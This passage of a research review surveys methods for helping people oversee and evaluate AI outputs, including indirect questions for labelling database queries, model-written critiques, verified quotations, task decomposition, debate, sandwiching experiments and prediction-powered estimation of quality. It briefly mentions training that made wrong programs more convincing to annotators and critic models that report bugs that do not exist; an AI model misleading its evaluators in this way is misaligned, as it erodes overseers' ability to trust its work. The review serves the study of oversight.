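The students matched the database experts overall, though they did worse on easy requests and better on hard ones. The experts wrote their queries without a model's help, so the comparison isn't quite between students and experts. APEL also depended on experts, because each prompt to Codex included several expert-written queries for the same database.

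The experts' 75% is the share of their 240 labels that the researchers left unchanged after correcting the other 61. Two of the researchers made the corrections by answering APEL's questions themselves, and they kept the original label whenever a request was ambiguous. A wrong label that none of the questions exposed would still count as correct, so the experts' true accuracy may be lower. Using APEL to set the standard could also have favoured APEL in the comparison, but Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections, which makes a large bias less likely.

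Many of the experts' errors show up only on particular data. One query for the youngest person returned a single name even when two people were tied for youngest. Another counted countries whose government was a "Republic" but missed any listed as a "Federal Republic". A third listed singers with their number of concerts but dropped singers who had given none. All three queries look right to someone reading the code but can be shown to be wrong with a table of a few rows.

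Later audits found even more errors in similar collections. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), SQL experts, helped by a model that flagged possible errors, found problems in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. These figures include ambiguous requests, so they aren't directly comparable with the 61 corrections. Correcting 100 BIRD examples raised one system's score from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place to first among 16. *SpotIt* (2025) uses formal verification to find tiny databases on which a model's query and the reference query return different results. In one case, a database with one patient and one laboratory record exposed a faulty condition in the reference query.

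### Estimating who makes mistakes

The students chose the right answer only 72% of the time, but APEL found the right program 75% of the time by combining several answers with Codex's prior. When the candidates included a correct program, as they did for 88% of requests, APEL chose it 85% of the time, compared with 67% for Codex alone.

After collecting the answers, the researchers replaced the fixed 0.3 chance of a random answer with

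P(random answer) = sigmoid(α + β + b)

where α depends on the annotator, β on the subject of the database, and b is a constant. They fitted these values without using the correct labels, by finding the ones that made the recorded answers most probable. Annotators who tended to agree with Codex and with each other got lower error rates. The model's predictions of which answers were right had a mean squared error of 0.185, only slightly better than the 0.20 from predicting 72% every time.

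When the researchers used one random annotator per request and deleted every program that conflicted with an answer, accuracy fell from 75% to 67%. On easy requests it was 75%, below the 78% Codex achieved without human help. Both the number of annotators and the treatment of mistakes changed, so the overall drop doesn't show how much the error model contributed.

The error model treats mistakes as random and independent, but annotators share some of them. One request asks how many friends Kyle has, which is ambiguous if the database contains two students named Kyle. If three annotators misread a request in the same way, the update would count their answers as three separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier example, three answers against A would reduce its probability from 0.6 to less than 0.01. The fitted model could make this worse, because it rates annotators as more reliable when they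 agree.

Some questions weren't easy even with small databases, such as one that required adding 170,115 and 50,456. Some students also complained that the work was boring and said they wouldn't want to do it again.

### Ten records instead of 33,295

Zhong and colleagues also ran APEL on a larger set of Spider requests with a simulated annotator who always picked the result of the original expert query. Codex's top choice was correct 72% of the time and APEL's was correct 91% of the time, where the highest possible score was 94%. When the simulated annotator saw Spider's own sample databases instead, accuracy was 86%. Those databases averaged 33,295 records, while APEL's had ten in total across all the questions about a request.

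The sample databases were used for only one question per request, though, while APEL could use up to three. With one question, APEL reached 81%, compared with 86% for a sample database, so a single tiny database is less informative than a huge one. But a person can answer questions about tiny databases, and can answer several.

The researchers ran a similar simulation with regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of text and reject others. The simulated annotator only had to say whether a given string should be accepted. GPT-4's top choice was right 64% of the time, and asking the annotator three questions raised this to 77%, the highest accuracy possible with the candidates GPT-4 had produced. Those questions used strings that some candidates accepted and others rejected. Accuracy reached only 68% when the annotator was instead shown strings that the top candidate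 accepted.

Simulations like these overstate how well the method works with people. APEL came within 3 points of its ceiling on database queries with the simulated annotator, but fell 13 points short with the students. One reason, according to the survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), is that a simulated user who consults the correct program always has an answer, even to questions that a real user would find ambiguous.

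### Clarifying what a user wants from code

Researchers have used the same idea to find out what a user meant. In Lahiri's (2026) *Intent Formalization*, a user asks for code to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], removing both. The request fits both results, and according to Lahiri only the user can say which specification is right. They can do so in seconds by choosing a result.

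*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024) tested this with 15 programmers, who had to find the correct program among a model's five suggestions or say that there wasn't one. They were right 40% of the time when they saw only the suggestions, and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests, each with an input and a proposed output, and the system removed the suggestions that conflicted with their answers. Indirect questions can therefore help people who can read code too. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the researchers had chosen tests that each ruled out one or two of the five suggestions.

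In a third version, the programmers supplied the output themselves and were right 64% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from 40%. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it, but when there was no proposed answer, half the programmers said 3. It seems easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one, but the researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. Wrong answers did more harm in this system because it deleted conflicting programs instead of lowering their probability.

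Non-programmers can miss flaws in code even when it is explained to them in plain language. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave marketing and sales staff explanations of how a model had analysed some sales data. They warned participants that the model often made mistakes and offered bonuses to those who found the most. In one task, the model had to estimate the effect of prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed. In another group, which saw the explanation laid out in steps, eight of nine noticed, but this layout didn't help much with other flaws. Participants were especially bad at noticing things the analysis had left out, and some asked for concrete data instead of a description of the method.

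The tasks were too different from APEL's for a direct comparison, but they show why a good question has to make the error visible. A user who reads an explanation has to think of the price the model didn't try, whereas a question about what the analysis predicts at $900 would reveal the gap immediately.

Another option is to ask the user directly which interpretation they meant. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) groups possible database queries by the decisions that distinguish them and lets the user choose between those decisions in readable form. It helped twelve participants recognise other interpretations of a request. This suits users who would understand the choice once they saw it, but showing a concrete result is probably safer when the difference is technical, such as how to count singers who have no concerts.

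People already prefer to check what code does. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of responses mentioned running the code, 19.4% reading it and 2.8% using a set of tests. A researcher who runs a program once on their own data may not try a case where a wrong program would give a different result from a correct one.

### A correct candidate and a sensible prior

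APEL can't choose a program that isn't on its list, so its ceiling in the human study was 88%. Lengthening the list brings diminishing returns. On the full set of requests, a correct program was among Codex's top 4 groups 89% of the time, its top 16 groups 94% and its top 32 groups 95%. If the model misunderstands a request in the same way every time, all the candidates may return the same result on every database, and then no question will reveal the mistake.

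The priors can also mislead. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) treated all the candidates as equally likely, which worked better than using the model's own probabilities in a game of guessing an animal. When candidates are equally likely, a yes-or-no question is most informative if it splits them evenly. With 16 candidates, an eight–eight split gains 1 bit, while a question that separates one candidate from the other 15 gains 0.34. On programming tasks, questions chosen for information gain led to more accurate code than questions the model chose unaided, though the gap was smaller for more capable models. All the answers were simulated, and the method didn't account for mistaken answers.

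Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, proved a limit on how many questions such a method needs. If answers are always correct and each is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits, the method finds a favourite with more than half the probability after at most

⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1 / 2p)⌋ + 1 questions

where p is the prior probability of the correct group of programs, and is at most ½. If p is 1/64 and each answer provides one bit, six questions are enough. But the favourite can still be wrong if a program with a higher prior fits every answer.

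This happened often in their experiments, where six fairly small models had to work out Python functions from examples alone. The program rated most likely before any questions was correct much less often than its probability suggested, so the method tended to stop too early. It still improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over letting the model choose its own questions, although the best accuracy was only 41.5%. The correct program supplied the answers to the questions, so the experiments didn't cover users who make mistakes, which Chan and Cotterell leave to later work.

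### When a model answers the questions

Developers can save annotators' time by having a model answer questions about behaviour. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) groups candidate programs by their outputs and has a model compare the outputs in pairs. The group that wins the most comparisons advances, so one wrong answer doesn't necessarily eliminate the right program. The model then looks for inputs that would split that group further. On average, ExPairT-LLM selected a correct program 13 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. It works only if at least one candidate is correct, and only for programs that turn an input into an output without changing anything else.

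*DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to database queries. The system builds a small database on which the two most popular candidate queries return different results, has a model solve the request separately in Python, and picks the query whose result is closer to the Python result. On BIRD, a correct query was among the candidates 58.8% of the time, but ordinary selection picked it only about 50% of the time. *DPC* beat choosing the most common result by at most 2.2 points, a gain that is hard to interpret because so many of BIRD's reference answers are wrong.

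A model that wrote the wrong query may make the same mistake about the request when it writes the Python, and the two wrong results will then agree. A person's answer is more useful because it comes from outside the model.

### Differences that no result shows

Two programs can return the same results even if one is much slower, harder to maintain or less secure. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that APEL can't choose between programs based on qualities such as speed or readability. It can also miss differences in behaviour that appear only on rare inputs. For example, a query might give a wrong result only for one particular date. If none of 1,000 random databases includes that date, APEL would merge the query with the correct one before asking anyone about it.

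APEL addresses one weakness in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, where wrong programs passed the few simple tests that annotators wrote. An annotator who has to invent tests may not think of one that exposes the mistake, while APEL searches for inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. But if training taught a model to make the same subtle mistake in every candidate, APEL would find no disagreement. Zhong and colleagues didn't train a model on APEL's labels, so they couldn't see whether this would happen.

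### Questions for a book summary

Zhong and colleagues didn't test APEL on book summaries or descriptions of distributions, so we have only arguments, and no evidence, about whether indirect questions would work for those outputs.

For several summaries of the same novel, the equivalent of a database would be a question whose answer depends on which summary is used. In one summary of *In an Instant*, Mo dies in the camper-van crash, but in the novel Finn does. If other summaries get this right, the question "Who dies in the crash?" would separate them from the one that doesn't. A model could generate many questions, answer each one from every summary, and choose the question with the highest expected information gain. The NarrativeQA check also used questions to test summaries, but those questions weren't chosen to separate one summary from another.

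The annotator still has to know from the novel who dies in the crash. A student can answer APEL's question from eight records because the database is invented and the right result depends on nothing outside it. The question about the crash does narrow the reading to one scene, which could cut 12 hours to a few minutes. A question about an event that never happens would help much less, because there would be no scene to find.

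Omissions are even harder to assess. If one summary mentions a murder and another doesn't, a question about the murder will show the difference, but the annotator still has to decide whether the murder matters to the plot. If every summary leaves out the murder, a model that writes questions only from the summaries won't write one about it.

The model that writes the summaries is a closer equivalent of a program, since both turn an input into an output. A developer could look for very short stories that two models summarise differently, and an annotator could read each story in a minute. This would work well for mistakes such as misreading a request for a dance as a proposal of marriage, but it wouldn't test how well a model copes with length. A query applies the same rules to eight records as to thousands, while a model that handles a one-page story perfectly may still confuse two characters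 over 300 pages.

### Samples for a description of a distribution

The equivalent of a database for comparing two descriptions of how collections of texts differ would be a sample of texts that fit one description but not the other. For example, articles about stadiums would separate "sports" from "athlete". An annotator could say which phrase fits each article, and the developer could then count how many of these articles came from each collection.

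The annotator's answer is weaker evidence here than in APEL, where one wrong result shows that a query is faulty. No single article can refute a claim about proportions, so the developer would need many, and both phrases could turn out to be true.

Finding the articles would also be difficult. Suppose the two phrases really disagree on 200 of 10,000 articles, and a model applying them makes independent mistakes on 5% of articles for each phrase. The model would report about 1,110 disagreements, of which only about 180 would be real, so people would have to check about six articles to find each real disagreement.

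## Giving the annotator critiques, quotations and arguments from a model

An annotator who can't search a whole book or program for mistakes may still recognise one when someone points it out. Developers can therefore have a model list an output's flaws, quote evidence, split the output into parts that are easier to check, or argue with another model in front of the annotator. The lower-level summaries of a book also help in this way. The annotator still makes the judgement, but bases it on material that a model chose.

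### Finding a flaw and confirming one

All of these methods assume that judging the help is easier than judging the output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and include some small tasks where it is plainly true. In one, a model alphabetises a list of words. To check the list yourself, you have to compare every neighbouring pair and look for missing words. If someone points out that the list puts "evolve" before "estimate", you can confirm the mistake at a glance.

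Critiques help an annotator only with mistakes that someone has found. A critic can prove that a sorted list of words is wrong by pointing to one misplaced word, but has no similarly short way to prove that the list is right. An annotator who receives no criticism of an output therefore can't tell whether the output is sound or the critic missed something.

Some flaws are also nearly as hard to confirm as to find. For example, an annotator who hasn't read a novel can't easily confirm that a scene in its summary never happens in the book. A false but plausible objection can make an annotator reject a good output. And annotators who expect the model to be right may stop checking, even when checking would be easy.

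### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary said that a story about a king was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned a video game. An annotator can confirm this in seconds, because the story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve".

In the main experiment, annotators listed every flaw they could find in summaries of passages of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Some of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. These annotators found about 50% more flaws than those without help and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries the model had written, compared with 54% for annotators without help, and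 gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

To test whether annotators were simply accepting bad critiques, the team asked people to write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and then check what the annotators reported. Annotators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers considered about the same share of the annotators' criticisms valid (73% without help and 71% with it), so the extra flaws they reported with help were mostly real. But annotators with help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, even though they could read the passages in full.

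Most of the model's critiques were about things the summary left out. That is encouraging for book summaries, where omissions are especially hard to spot.

A model may also detect a flaw without describing it, which doesn't help an annotator who sees only the model's critiques. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell flawed answers from good ones with how well they could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them as models grew.

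### Critiques of code, and bugs that aren't there

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT with RLHF to review code from ChatGPT. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside a directory called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a directory with a similar name would also pass the check, which a programmer can confirm by thinking of "/safedir2".

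The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them, so that it would know what reviewers should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code, spending about fifty minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On code with mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, which were usually easier for people to spot, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

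CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by making critiques longer or shorter, but they didn't know which setting would be best for collecting training data.

The harm from invented bugs depends on how common real ones are. Suppose 20 programs in 100 have a serious bug, and a critic finds 16 of them but also reports a serious bug in 24 of the 80 good programs. Only 40% of its reports are correct. An annotator who believes them all will reject 24 good programs. Checking them all means investigating 40 specific claims rather than reviewing 100 whole programs.

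Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments checked them to some extent. They often deleted comments, and their final critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques also covered more of the serious problems than those of contractors working alone, but no more than CriticGPT's did. They added new comments less often, so they probably wouldn't catch a bug that CriticGPT had missed.

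The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that gap must come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

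McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted judgements. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. Annotators who read the same mistaken critique could all make the same error.

### Real quotations and false answers

A quotation seems safer than a critique, because a program can check that the words appear in the source. *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) trained a model called GopherCite to back up each answer with a passage copied from a web page. Raters judged its answers good and properly supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure of, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

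But a real quotation can support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings", based on the advertising slogan. A source may be wrong, out of date or meant as a joke, or another page may contradict it. In fiction, the narrator may be unreliable, as in the short story whose hero claims to want a simple life. An annotator can't detect these problems from the quotation alone.

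*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested which parts of a model's help are useful. Crowdworkers marked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. A fact-checking model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Groups averaging about 72 crowdworkers saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it.

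The most important results are for the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided people did better. Only one of the nine versions of help significantly improved people's accuracy. It gave them search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict, which people didn't see, was right, and left it about the same when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

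Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% on sentences the model had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unaided people on sentences the model had misjudged, and the two effects cancelled out. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be useful even when the verdict is wrong, because a model can find the right page and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

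On the full set, the model alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. The best arrangement, at 91.3%, used the model's verdict when the model was confident and the majority vote of people with quotations when it wasn't. With unaided people instead, the same arrangement was right 89.3% of the time, so the quotations helped mostly in a small number of difficult cases.

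The quotations no longer helped in a later round, after the pool of crowdworkers had more practice and unaided individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate overall. A developer who tests an aid only on new annotators could therefore keep using it after it has started to reduce accuracy.

### Splitting a program into parts that people can repair

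A model can also rearrange the output itself to make it easier to check. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model divide flawed solutions to programming problems into smaller pieces, each with its own subtask. Some ways of dividing a program are useless to the reader, so the team recorded whether people managed to repair a divided program and how long it took. The model then used these records as examples to criticise, improve and rank its own ways of dividing new programs.

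In 177 hours of tests with people, non-experts solved 33.3% more problems with this help, worked 3.3 times as fast, and matched experts who worked without it. The reward here is almost the opposite of the one that produced tangled code in Wen's experiment on misleading programs. However, participants had to repair the programs, and running a test can confirm a repair. The help may be less useful for deciding whether an undivided program is already correct.

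*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports much more mixed results from a model that hadn't learned from people's repairs. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, and people answered the ones it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 points on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, but fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison covered only 122 questions from eight datasets, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

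The failure on deception is more informative. Splitting the task gave no improvement on any of the three datasets where people had to detect dishonest or suspicious behaviour. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every subtask correctly without considering the actual question.

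### Debates about passages the judge hasn't read

A single model can leave out anything that doesn't support its conclusion. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

In the first tests with long passages, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to QuALITY questions, then showed both to judges who didn't have time to read the whole passage. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, and neither did a second round of counter-arguments in a follow-up experiment. Extracts that people had picked from the passage did help, much as quotations later did for the crowdworkers in Jain's experiment.

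Michael and colleagues (2023) got a better result with the same kind of question. Their judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal from the passage, and the exchange could continue for several rounds. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor any arguments.

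The later, successful debates were longer than the ones that failed, and both sides could quote exactly from a text the judge couldn't see. Their baselines were also easier to beat, because Parrish's unaided judges had some time with the passage and Khan's had none. No single experiment separated the effects of these differences. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors with a single human adviser in Michael's study occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the passage can quote that evidence.

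This advantage may disappear when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without such text, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of at most 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate, and about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

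Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, who again argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly corrected some judges' mistakes, but they still weren't reliable, since guessing would give 50%. The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is also weaker than it looks. The percentages imply about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, which gives the nine-point difference in final accuracy a standard error of nearly eight points. The debate group also had more room to improve, since it started ten points lower.

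Voting looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had seen a debate and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Debates had inconsistent effects on model judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though Claude's drop could be chance. A developer can't assume that a debate format that works for people will also work for a model judge.

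### Comparing assisted non-experts with experts

Researchers can measure whether any of this help works only if they know the right answers and the people being helped do not. Cotra suggested a way to arrange this, called sandwiching, in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reported the first experiment based on it.

The model knows more about the task than a group of non-experts and less than a group of experts. The non-experts use the method under test to try to get good work out of the model, and are not allowed to consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then assess the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a model trained on both medical research and uninformed social media posts.

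*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure as the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. If non-experts score 50% alone and 70% with help, and experts score 90%, the help has closed half the gap. This shows how far the aided non-experts' judgements still fall short of careful ones, which a comparison with unaided non-experts alone would not show.

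Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. They used questions with known answers instead of experts, and let participants chat with the model but not retrain it. Five people answered 100 MMLU exam questions, and another five answered 100 QuALITY questions with five minutes for each, too little time to read the passage. People helped by the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

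These results come from only four people per task, which is a very small sample. The team excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the passages). The exclusion makes sense, because someone who outperforms the model isn't a non-expert.

A later reanalysis also makes the result on exam questions less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people were less likely to answer these questions correctly if they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting the model's answer. The strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, because each knows things the other doesn't, but it never requires the person to detect a mistake in the model's reasoning.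 It also becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

### When the model does better alone

Whether a person improves on the model depends on two kinds of change to the model's answers. Let m be how often the model is right, a how often the person accepts a right answer, and c how often the person corrects a wrong one. Then

accuracy with help = m × a + (1 − m) × c

The person is more accurate than the model only if the wrong answers they correct, (1 − m) × c, outnumber the right answers they reject, m × (1 − a).

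In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and answered again. The model's direct answers were correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer.

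Across the study, the model's direct answers were wrong 192 times, and people still reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. Judging by the overall score, they also rejected about 103 of its 576 right answers. They succeeded by exposing a contradiction or piecing together useful information in only 40 of the 72 cases. In 20 others, the model itself had argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

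Some people first read a very short debate in which the model argued for both answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, which wasn't a significant difference overall. But they were significantly more accurate than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. Reading the opposing argument made them less inclined to go along with the model.

More time and access to the internet didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and half also received suggestions of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Experts confirmed that, whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one suggestion was likely to point people towards the right answer. People with suggestions scored 73%, compared with 74% for those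 without. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when they were wrong.

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. If a model is right 95% of the time and a person rejects one in ten of its right answers, accuracy falls by 9.5 percentage points, and correcting every one of the model's mistakes would regain only 5. This matters when interpreting the debate experiments, because someone who always agrees with an adviser that is wrong half the time scores 50%, which is much easier to beat than the accuracy of a model that picks its own answer and is usually right.

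People also differ in how they use help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke tasks up and reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often handed over the task and checked the result superficially. This habit is a problem for any method meant to let non-experts do the work of experts.

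Xu, Dahmani and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, with questions on general knowledge, fact-checking, long passages and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, while majority votes of unaided crowdworkers were correct on 49.9%. On the questions where the model was least confident, the team showed people its two most likely answers with an explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to choose the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

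People could have helped on only 8.9% of the questions, those where the model was wrong and the unaided majority was right. Sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%, but the model's confidence did not identify them well. The team's best method of dividing the questions between people and the model reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points better than using the model for everything. The participants were members of the public, so experts might have corrected more of the model's mistakes, but their time would have cost more.

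## Estimating quality from a few careful judgements

A developer might be able to get careful judgements of only a hundred of a model's outputs, but can have a model judge or hurried annotators score the rest. These judges often make the same mistakes, so an average of thousands of their scores can be very precise but wrong. By comparing their scores with the careful judgements on the same hundred outputs, the developer can estimate their average error and correct for it.

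### Correcting a cheap average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined a small set of careful measurements with predictions from a machine-learning system. Their examples came from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology, but the method also works for judgements of AI outputs. Call an output's cheap score f and its careful score y. Then

estimate = average of f over all N outputs + average of (y − f) over the n checked outputs

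Suppose a model judge gives 1,000 outputs an average score of 0.80. Experts score a random 100 of these outputs, on average 0.12 lower than the judge did. The estimated average expert score for all 1,000 outputs is then 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

The judge's bias cancels out. If the judge added another 0.05 to every score, the first average would rise by 0.05 and the second would fall by 0.05. The judge's scores still help, because they show whether the hundred outputs the experts scored were unusually good or bad. If the judge's scores for that hundred averaged 0.84, the experts' scores would average 0.72. A developer who used only the experts' scores would then overestimate the model, but the corrected estimate would still be 0.68.

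The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change from one random sample to another, is approximately

Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

The first term is small because N is large. The second is small only if the gap between the judge's score and the careful score is about the same for every output. If the judge always scored outputs exactly 0.12 too high, the second term would be zero and one careful check would be enough to measure the error.

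Real judges are less regular. Suppose each score is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for an unacceptable one, and the verdicts divide like this:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accepts | 66% | 14% |
| Judge rejects | 2% | 18% |

This judge is right 84% of the time. Var(f) is 0.16 and Var(y − f) is about 0.146, so the estimate has a variance of 0.00016 + 0.00146 = 0.00162 and a standard error of 0.040. The 100 expert judgements alone would have a standard error of 0.047, and it would take about 135 of them to reach 0.040. A thousand of the judge's verdicts therefore save about 35 expert judgements, and ten thousand would save only about 48.

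### When the cheap scores add nothing

Now replace that judge with one that accepts 80% of outputs at random. The standard error rises to 0.063, which is worse than using the experts alone, because the random verdicts only add noise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness in the original method by giving the cheap scores an adjustable weight, λ. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the formula is

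estimate = λ × (average of f over the unchecked outputs) + average of (y − λf) over the checked outputs

If λ is 0, the cheap scores have no effect. If it is 1, they count in full, as in the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any value fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. The value that gives the smallest variance is

λ = Cov(y, f) / (Var(f) × (1 + n/N))

where N is now the number of unchecked outputs and the covariance, Cov, measures how closely the two scores rise and fall together. For the random judge, λ is 0. For the judge in the table it is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error to 0.038 and makes the 100 careful judgements worth about 154.

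With an unlimited supply of optimally weighted cheap scores, n careful judgements estimate quality as precisely as n / (1 − ρ²) careful judgements would alone, where ρ is the correlation between cheap and careful scores.

| Correlation with careful scores | What 100 careful judgements are worth |
| --- | --- |
| 0.11 | 101 |
| 0.29 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The two lowest correlations are between the short-story writers' ratings and the scores from BooookScore and the claim-checking judge. Judges that weak would save a developer almost no careful judgements. Even a judge with a correlation of 0.7 can only cut the number of careful judgements needed by about half.

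### Errors that the correction leaves in place

The method estimates the average score that careful annotators would give, so their mistakes carry over into the estimate. If the *STORYSUMM* freelancers were the careful annotators, for example, the estimate would settle near 63.5%, even though at most 37.5% of the summaries were faithful. Adding cheap scores would only make the wrong figure look more certain.

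The careful judgements also have to cover the outputs whose quality the developer wants to know. Suppose the developer trains the model on the judge's scores, and the judge's average rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Subtracting the old correction of 0.12 suggests that the model improved from 0.68 to 0.78. But if training only made wrong answers more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found with their annotators, the true figure may still be 0.68, which would make the gap 0.22.

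Only new careful judgements would reveal this, and it may take many. With 100 checks before training and 100 after, the change of 0.10 in the gap has a standard error of nearly 0.06, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 each time, the standard error falls to about 0.03. At an hour per judgement, testing one round of training would then take 800 hours of expert work.

Correcting an average doesn't make the judge better at telling good outputs from bad ones. Subtracting 0.12 from every score leaves their order unchanged, and a reward model fitted to comparisons learns only from differences between scores. A developer can therefore use the corrected average to tell whether training worked, but the correction doesn't improve the scores used in training.

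### Choosing which outputs to check

It seems wasteful to spend expert time on outputs the judge is sure about. Suppose the judge in the earlier example is confident on 800 outputs and unsure on 200:

| | Outputs | Judge's error rate | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge confident | 800 | 8% | −0.06 |
| Judge unsure | 200 | 48% | −0.36 |

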